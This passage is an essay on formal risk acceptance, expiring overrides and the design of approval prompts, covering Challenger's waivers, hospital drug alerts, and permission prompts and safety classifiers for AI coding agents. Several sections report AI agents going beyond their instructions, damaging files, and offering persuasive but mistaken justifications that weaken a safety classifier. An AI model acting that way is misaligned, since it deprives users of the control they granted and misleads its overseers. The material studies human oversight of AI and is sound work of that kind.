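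Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had burned through the first seal in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup. In July, NASA's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a *launch constraint*, which barred further flights until someone dealt with the problem or justified flying anyway. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On 28 January 1986, seals in a different booster joint failed and all seven of Challenger's crew died.

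The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the six waivers. Mulloy could impose the constraint and lift it, and each safe flight made the next waiver easier to justify. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed its rules, under which waivers were common. If she was right, the rules needed to make a seventh waiver harder to obtain than the first, because stricter obedience to the existing rules would not have helped.

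The US Navy's training certificates had expiry dates, but ships kept sailing after those dates had passed. In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant vessels in separate accidents, killing 17 sailors. That September, GAO told Congress that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. More than two-thirds of these had been expired for at least five months. The expired share had grown more than fivefold in about two years. Commanders approved written plans for managing the gaps.

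Up-to-date certificates might not have prevented the collisions, because investigators also found fatigue, poor watchkeeping and confusion over the McCain's steering controls. But the growing backlog showed that the ships had too many missions to leave enough time for training. If a missing certificate had kept a ship in port, commanders would have had to cancel missions or find time for the training. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Representative Joe Courtney recalled at the 2026 Osprey hearing that Congress had legislated after the collisions, and he suggested putting some of the Osprey recommendations into law too.

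### Fixed terms in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most developed rules for acceptances that expire. Under the *Risk Management Framework* (2018) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a senior official examines the evidence about an information system's security and accepts the remaining risk of running it by signing an *authorisation to operate*. The authorisation sets conditions and usually a termination date, which in defence has typically been up to three years away. A separate plan lists the known weaknesses, with the tasks, resources and dates for correcting them. An official who takes over the role has to review the existing authorisation and sign a new one to accept the risk.

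A three-year term can be too long when developers change the software every week, because the official's evidence is soon out of date. It can also be too short when a system has hardly changed, because preparing a new authorisation can still take months of paperwork.

The Department of Defense began allowing *continuous authorisation* in 2022. A development team qualifies by continuously monitoring its security controls, actively defending the system against attacks and securing its software supply chain. The authorisation remains valid as long as the team meets these requirements. In September 2025 the department announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that makes continuous monitoring and authorisation central. The department criticised the old process for relying on static checklists and manual work.

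Continuous authorisation replaces the end date with triggers for a new decision. This works well for changes a computer can detect, such as a missing security update. But it cannot detect when the system is no longer worth the risk or when a better alternative has become available. If no trigger occurs, nobody has to decide again, and the acceptance may become as permanent as the Osprey's.

Relying on alarms is riskier with AI. The release monitor cannot report the faults it misses, so the operator learns about them only when a mechanic finds one or an aircraft gets into trouble. Automatic triggers are still worth having, but a standing acceptance for an AI system should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing appears to have changed.

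### When an AI acceptance should expire

A single-action acceptance should cover one flight. If an aircraft with a suspect pump makes four flights before a mechanic inspects it, the chance of an accident is about four times what the manager accepted. The acceptance should also lapse if the departure is delayed by more than a few hours or the monitor receives worse readings.

A standing acceptance should expire when the model changes, but if the supplier updates the monitor every month, 12 full reviews a year would soon become a formality. The operator could instead test each update on recorded data from the past year's 400 holds. If the new version misses any of the 20 real faults that the old one caught, the acceptance expires at once. If it catches them all, the acceptance continues until its normal end date.

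This test is useful but limited. A version that would catch only 86% of such faults still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20, and the recordings contain no faults that the old version missed. The operator should add such missed faults as mechanics discover them. The operator also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce every update, because a supplier that hosts the model itself could change it unnoticed.

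A change of context should also end the acceptance, even if the model stays the same. This could be a new aircraft type or a much colder airport for the release monitor, or a new tool or wider permissions for an AI agent. If a company has accepted the risk of an agent making mistakes when drafting customer refunds, it needs a new acceptance before the agent can pay them, because a person may no longer see a mistake before the money leaves.

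Expiry must take effect even if nobody remembers the date. The departure system should stop relying on an expired acceptance and switch to the operator's chosen fallback, such as checking the pumps before every flight. It should warn the signer a few weeks ahead so that the switch does not come as a surprise.

### A cap on accumulated overrides

The operator also needs a limit on the combined risk of its overrides, since the risk over 20 years is far greater than that of any one release. It could set the limit at 0.001 expected accidents, the point where a catastrophic risk moves from Serious to High in the defence matrix. The director of operations could accept overrides until the total risk over the past 12 months would exceed the limit. Further requests would go to the accountable executive.

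| Type of override | Expected fatal accidents | Number that fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average hold | 0.00005 | 20 |
| Fuel pump hold | 0.00015 | 6 |
| Hold under conditions new to the monitor | 0.001 | 1 |

A cap based on risk is fairer than a simple count, which would treat all three types alike. But managers close to the limit will be tempted to lower their risk estimates. The operator can prevent some of this by also capping the total number of overrides at 20. It should use a rolling 12 months, because a total that resets every January would allow 20 overrides in December and another 20 a few weeks later.

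The operator should keep one total for the whole company. If five managers each had their own allowance, the company could accept five times the intended risk without anyone exceeding a limit, much as the Osprey's risks accumulated one assessment at a time. The total should also include the known errors covered by standing acceptances. The accountable executive should sign for it every three months, after comparing the predicted number of faults with the number mechanics found in the released aircraft.

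The cap is meant to make a senior person ask why overrides are so frequent. If a faulty batch of sensors is causing false alarms, for example, the executive can pay to replace the sensors. A flight released under the twenty-first override is no more dangerous than one released under the first, so the cap should not make a justified release impossible. Emergency releases should count towards the total, but the cap should never block them.

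### Making each renewal harder

An official who has accepted a risk has some interest in having been right and will find it awkward to refuse the same risk later, so the next renewal should go to someone more senior. For the missed fuel pump fault, the director of operations could sign for the first 90 days if the risk is Serious. The accountable executive would have to sign for the second 90 days, and the board for any longer period. By contrast, OMB's yearly certification of AI waivers leaves each renewal to the same chief AI officer.

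Each renewal request should begin with the previous plan and explain what happened to it. If a supplier missed its delivery date, the new signer should see the old date beside the new one, and the number of earlier renewals. With this rule, the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch would have known that a restriction had been waived six times.

The evidence for this rule comes from accidents rather than trials. Escalation can also overload senior officials who know little about technical subjects such as fuel pumps. Staff may split a continuing risk into "new" ones so that approval starts again at the lowest level. An auditor can look for this by checking whether a supposedly new risk has the same cause and precautions as an expired one.

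Some risks, such as bird strikes, will never go away, and having the board review them every 90 days would waste its time. If nobody can reduce a risk further at a reasonable cost, a sufficiently senior official could accept it for several years, with triggers for reopening the decision. The request should show which alternatives the engineers considered and what each would cost, to make it harder to avoid the next renewal just by claiming that nobody can reduce the risk.

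## Designing the approval step so that the signer can judge

A manager will usually accept the risk of an override by answering an on-screen prompt. Even if the prompt links to a complete acceptance file, with an end date and a running total, the manager can press "approve" without reading it. Whether the manager judges the risk depends partly on how often prompts appear, what they show first and what the manager must do before the button works.

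### Automation bias and alert fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced it to how people divide limited attention between tasks. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings because most earlier ones were false. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can get so used to overriding alerts that they miss the true ones too.

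Automation bias leads a manager to trust the release monitor's hold and delay the aircraft, while alert fatigue leads the manager to release it. With an AI agent, both tendencies favour approval, because the agent recommends the action and its request is one more interruption. The same would be true if the operator added an AI assistant that advised managers on which aircraft to release.

Experience makes alert fatigue worse. If a manager released every held aircraft without looking, 19,999 of every 20,000 flights would end without a fatal accident, so the manager would almost never see a reason to start looking.

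### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with overrides to proceed. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

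Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed the overrides and judged whether each was appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
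| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Poor kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |

The range for drug interactions is wide. Judges within a study usually agreed closely, so the differences between studies probably come from the alerts, the doctors and each study's criteria. Two hospitals could therefore have the same override rate even if doctors at one judge the alerts well and doctors at the other barely read them. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

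Even clinicians who frequently override warnings are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates and found that 68.2% were appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Locked medicine cabinets are a closer parallel to a held aircraft. A nurse can override the lock and take out a medicine before a pharmacist checks the prescription. A review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, describes nurses doing this habitually in non-urgent cases, partly because of queues and confusion about which overrides were allowed. People will use an override as a shortcut if the normal route is slow, so the invented operator may reduce override requests more by getting mechanics to held aircraft quickly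 than by redesigning the prompt.

### Permission prompts for AI coding agents

AI coding agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. As with the hospital alerts, most of these approvals may be correct, because most commands are harmless.

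Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how well people notice harmful commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

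The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. But the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, which casts doubt on the idea that a person will catch what a classifier misses.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its plans, so users no longer approve each action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. Users cannot approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, without leaving this mode or running the command themselves.

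The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. In the missed cases, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. An acceptance form can prevent this confusion by naming the exact action.

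Alert fatigue can also return after an AI system takes over the routine approvals. In the same tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would correctly block about eight actions in 10,000 and wrongly block about 40. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see far fewer prompts, but five out of six would still be false alarms.

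Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, it was 70%, compared with 43% among the rest. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems. Training managers with stories of past accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

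### Fewer requests, limits and batches

Some hospital evidence supports reducing the number of prompts as a remedy. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the software warned about certain painkillers only if a patient's genes made them riskier. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, far more than in most of the older studies. But acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so targeting probably explains only part of the higher rate.

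Targeting includes choosing the right recipient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital-admission alert that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Someone who keeps receiving prompts meant for others will learn to dismiss them.

Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee that the signer will pay closer attention to each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions. A third group wrote rules in advance that allowed a category of action, blocked it, or told the assistant to ask.

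| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model screened actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the risk was under control. Yan assigned some participants to this group without randomising, and a short session may not have tired the others enough to show the benefit of fewer prompts. Still, the result suggests that a long list of "ask first" rules may protect less than an operator expects.

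A limit on requests per signer addresses fatigue more directly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action for review let through more danger than sending about two-thirds of them. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so a limit cannot make up for a prompt that people do not understand. When a signer reaches the limit, the block should stay in place until another authorised person is available. Otherwise, anyone who wants an approval has a reason to flood the signer with requests.

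Batch approval reduces prompts by combining several actions into one decision. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without noticing any danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

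For held aircraft, a batch can also hide the total risk. Suppose the monitor holds eight aircraft for the same fuel pump warning. Releasing one carries a fatal accident risk of about one in 6,700, which is Serious on the defence matrix. Releasing all eight brings the expected number of fatal accidents to 0.0012, which is High, so the request should go to the accountable executive. The screen should show that total and let the signer remove individual aircraft. But grouping the holds is useful because it prompts the signer to ask whether they share a cause. If a faulty software update caused all eight warnings, engineers may be able to clear them together, but if the pumps came from the same defective production lot, all eight aircraft may be unsafe.

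### Deciding before seeing the advice

A recommendation can change how much evidence people require, even if they get just as many answers right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a particular theme. People who saw an AI recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people working alone. Neither adding an explanation nor knowing more about the task prevented this. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those working alone, but took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. A manager who sees "recommend release" may need less evidence to release an aircraft.

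The usual countermeasure is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can continue. For example, the screen can require the manager to enter an assessment before it shows the AI's. In one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, according to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three versions failed when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

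A medical trial also gives reason to doubt that signers should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis first with doctors who recorded their own first. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, which was not a significant difference, but the first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI working alone scored well above doctors who had only conventional resources, so being swayed by it often helped. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI error in only 0.2% of observations.

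If an AI assistant is nearly always right, asking for the manager's view first may add little except delay. Asking first is easier to justify for the hypothetical operator, because a wrong release can kill people, while a wrong refusal leads only to an extra inspection. Recording the manager's first answer also lets the operator see later whether the AI changed the decision.

### Consequences, reasons and delays

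A prompt can fail by not showing what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) showing an action's consequences and whether the user can undo them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line displays of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without reading them.

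Clear descriptions are not enough. Yan's prompts stated in plain language what the assistant would do, including any amount of money, and people who approved each action individually still let through 40% of the unrequested ones. In a trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased AI advice on clinicians. In five experiments summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A graph of the fuel pump's pressure beside one from a normal flight would be easier to check than a page about how the monitor works.

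Many systems require a written reason for an override. In the hospital studies, common reasons included "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before", and some doctors selected "other" and left the text box empty. Some of these reasons were medically sound, but a doctor could choose them without thinking about the patient. If the release form offers a menu of reasons, managers will soon learn which one lets them finish the form fastest.

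A more specific question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Participants found "what if" questions more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less, and combining both kinds may have been counterproductive. The release form should therefore have one question about assumptions, and the operator should not choose its wording based on which version managers like.

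Some evidence supports a minimum delay if the system uses it selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds after seeing an AI recommendation whenever they rated their trust in it above eight out of ten. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their final decisions. If every request has the same delay, managers can look at something else until the approval button becomes active. It would be more useful to activate the button only after the manager has opened the readings and recorded an estimate, although this doesn't prove that the manager studied the readings.

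People learn to click through an added step when it appears every time, the right answer is nearly always yes, and nothing on the screen helps them spot an exception. Added steps can also lead people to bypass the approval system. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 80 of the 290 file-damage reports involved automatic approval. An operator that adds steps to the release form should check whether managers have begun sharing passwords or getting colleagues to relabel holds as inspected.

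### When an AI system writes the summary

The invented operator might use an AI assistant to prepare release requests. For the fuel pump hold, the assistant could search the maintenance records and write that a loose sensor probably caused the pressure drop, with links to three similar cases. This would save time and might find a record the manager would have missed. But the manager would then rely on an AI system for both the argument and the choice of evidence.

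Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answers with cited sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians' responses to wrong advice varied greatly with whether they thought the citations supported it. In cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the results suggest that links to real records can make a wrong summary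 more persuasive, so requiring the assistant to cite its sources does not solve the problem.

The manager needs some information that the assistant did not write or select. The pressure readings should come directly from the aircraft's data system. A fixed database query should count the similar holds and real faults, using groups the operator defined in advance. The independent reviewer should form a view before reading the summary. A new measurement, such as a mechanic's test of the sensor, would be the best check. A second AI summary based on the same records would be much weaker, because both systems could overlook the same missing or mislabelled entry.

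The assistant should also not know what the manager wants. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. If a manager types "we need this aircraft at six, please prepare the release", the assistant may slant the summary towards release, and the manager may then take the summary as confirmation.

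Independence is harder to arrange when an AI agent writes the request for its own action. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its classifier reviews an action, because they might contain persuasive but mistaken justifications. Including the messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that had gone beyond their instructions. A human signer may benefit from similar protection. If an agent asks to delete a customer database, a separate program should list the records that would be lost, and an engineer should test whether the backup can restore them. The signer can read the agent's reasons after seeing the list and the test result.

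If no independent information is available in time, the manager should treat the fault as real, as under conditions new to the monitor, and send the request to the accountable executive. The summary can still be a reason to keep the aircraft on the ground, since acting on a mistaken warning leads only to an unnecessary inspection.

### The release monitor's approval screen

The fields below appear in order, filled in for the fuel pump hold.

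| Field | What the manager sees or enters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Release this aircraft for one flight without an inspection | Prevents a vague approval from covering something else |
| Readings | Pump pressure on the last flight, beside a normal flight | Lets the manager check the warning quickly |
| Record | 6 real faults in 40 similar holds | Shows how often this warning is right |
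| First view | Estimated chance of a fault, and a choice of release, inspect or unsure | Records the manager's judgement before any advice |
| Consequences | A fatal accident chance of about one in 6,700, with 150 people on board | States what the manager would be accepting |
| Alternatives | A two-hour inspection for $5,000, a spare aircraft or cancellation | Makes clear that release is not the only way forward |
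| Advice | The reviewer's comments, any objections and the AI summary | Opens only after the first view |
| Key assumption | "What must be true for this flight to be safe, and how did you check it?" | Requires a specific answer, with no menu |
| Running total | Fifth of 20 overrides; this one uses 15% of the yearly risk cap | Shows the release as part of a practice |
| Decision | Inspect first, ask for more information, or release once | Leaves the hold in place if nobody answers |

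There is no "always allow" button. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. They also recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to refuse a whole approach. The manager should therefore be able to reject all further requests about this pump until a mechanic has inspected it. Otherwise, a dispatcher could keep resubmitting the request until someone agreed.

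In the listed emergencies, a short version should show only the action and the readings before the person gives a name and a reason.

The operator can check the design against six conditions for human control, which *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) takes from NATO research. The person must be free to choose, be able to change what happens and have enough time. They must also understand the situation and the system, and be able to predict what the system will do. The screen helps most with understanding. It cannot give the manager more time before a departure or make it safe to refuse a superior. If those conditions are missing, the manager has what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible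 for harm they have no power to prevent.

The full screen might take 15 minutes to complete. At 20 overrides a year, a senior manager would spend five hours on it, which is little time for decisions that could kill 150 people.

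## What naming one person changes, and what it does not

The approval screen records the name of the manager who released the aircraft. Formal acceptance relies on the idea that people judge a risk more carefully if they know they will have to answer for it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide, but they do not always decide better. Very few of the experiments involved advice from a machine.

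### Accountability and automated advice

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to press a button. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, the aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation does not show which came first, since relying on an aid may make people feel less responsible.

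In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Some had to answer for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their speed or how well they followed the target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit.

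A manager at the invented operator can be accountable for several things at once. If the manager has to explain every late departure but rarely has to explain a release, the signature on the release form will probably have little effect.

The result was harder to reproduce with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots in a simulated airline-type cockpit. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, perhaps because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the data afterwards, so it may be that careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

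Later studies are few and mixed. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation. One was the 2000 experiment, and the other was *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, which had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among accountable students. León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent. This shows more engagement, but not that accountability helps people catch the agent's mistakes.

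The closest test of a signature is probably *Check the box!* (2023), in which 93 people, mostly students, chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to select five of ten applicants. The researchers deliberately made the dashboard overrate two unqualified applicants and underrate one good one for each job. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

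One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group (3.50 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not check more. Another group, which read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information, did check more. Across the whole experiment, people who checked more also chose better applicants.

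Skitka found something similar in another version of the flight task, where the aid gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of them, and students whose trainers told them they must verify every instruction followed 3.31. Those who had learned about the specific errors people make with automation followed only 2.59. Yet in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security problems with AI agents were less careful than others. The students may have done better because they received a specific warning just before they started, whereas the developers had general knowledge they may have acquired months earlier. A release form should therefore state how the monitor and its advisers tend to fail, next to the space for the manager's name.

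### An audience with known views

Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the most influential review of the earlier research, concluded that the effect of accountability depends on the audience and the timing. People are most likely to think self-critically if, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know, and if that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask.

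Without these conditions, accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to adopt its view, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking the problem through. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend what they did. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted" forms of accountability improve judgement.

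An ordinary signature fails several of these tests. The manager at the invented operator knows that the director of operations wants flights to leave on time. If the manager has already told the crew to board, he or she uses the form to justify that decision. *Do the Right Thing* found this kind of conformity among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

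Accountability can still help professionals under better conditions. Accountable Governance, a research website at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators judged an ambiguous case with conflicting information. Accountability improved their recall and kept them from overweighting what they read last.

It also matters whether managers answer for their reasoning or for the result. In laboratory experiments, people who are accountable for their process usually search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities better. But Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that these experiments seldom told participants which process the evaluator would consider good. Participants therefore had to think of a defence that anyone would accept. In a company with a standard form, employees know what a good process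 looks like on paper, and they may follow it even if it is inadequate.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the opposite problem with accountability for results. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to make earnings grow steadily. A maintenance manager judged on the share of releases that turned out well could likewise improve their record by releasing many obvious false alarms.

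For overrides, accidents are also too rare to separate good managers from bad ones. At 20 average releases a year, the operator would expect one fatal accident in 1,000 years. Even if a careless manager's releases were ten times as dangerous, that manager would probably retire without an accident. Judging managers by crashes would leave nearly all of them with a perfect record and punish an occasional unlucky one. It would be better to judge them by the reasons they gave at the time and what mechanics later found in the aircraft.

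The operator can come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions with little effort. Before showing any readings, the screen could tell the manager that someone from outside operations may ask about the decision the next day. That person should know the equipment and not reveal a preference in advance. The wording matters too. Patil and colleagues suggest that a request to "help us to understand" a view conveys more respect than a demand to defend it, although researchers have not fully tested how such small differences affect decisions.

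### Independent checks and countersignatures

Naming one person does not guarantee a careful decision, and naming a second may not help. In Skitka's experiment with 48 single students and 48 pairs, the pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. The second person in each pair had to do arithmetic as well as help monitor, much as a second manager would have other work.

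Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an *independent double-check*, the second nurse works out the dose and checks the medicine without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares the answer and the second confirms it. A countersignature on a release form is usually a primed check.

In 2020, Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and found too little evidence to conclude that it reduces errors more than a single check does. Only three of the studies were good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and most did not make clear whether the checks were independent.

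A study the following year helps explain the weak results. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Australia. The hospital required double-checks for 3,563 of the doses.

| How nurses checked the 3,563 doses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Single check | 231 | 6.5% |

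For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. In practice, the hospital had tested countersignatures, and 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence would have helped. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the hospital did not require it, and errors were less common among those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt, and a colleague who hears it knows what to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, since nobody assigned the checks at random.

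A randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave a more favourable result. They gave 43 pairs of nurses a case with two planted errors. All of the pairs who had to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong medicine, compared with 54% of those using a single check. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the single-check group. The sample was small, and nurses in a simulation may expect a trick. But the study shows that a second check can work, and that two people can still miss the same error most of the time.

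Independence between approvers is worth protecting because it reduces the number of unsafe releases that both approve. Suppose each of two managers would wrongly approve 30% of unsafe releases. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 9%. If the second always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. Real reviewers will usually fall between these figures because they read the same records and had similar training.

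If the invented operator's independent reviewer and the manager reach different estimates, the aircraft should stay on the ground until they find out why. The chief pilot's concurrence is worth having even if the chief pilot finds no additional errors, but the operator should not count it as an independent technical check.

### The moral crumple zone

The signature also matters after an accident, when investigators look for the person who allowed the flight. That person may become what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

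One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the designers had given them a light that did not show the valve's actual position.

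An experiment on public attitudes supports part of the idea. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. These were quick judgements by strangers, and a court or a company inquiry would hear much more evidence.

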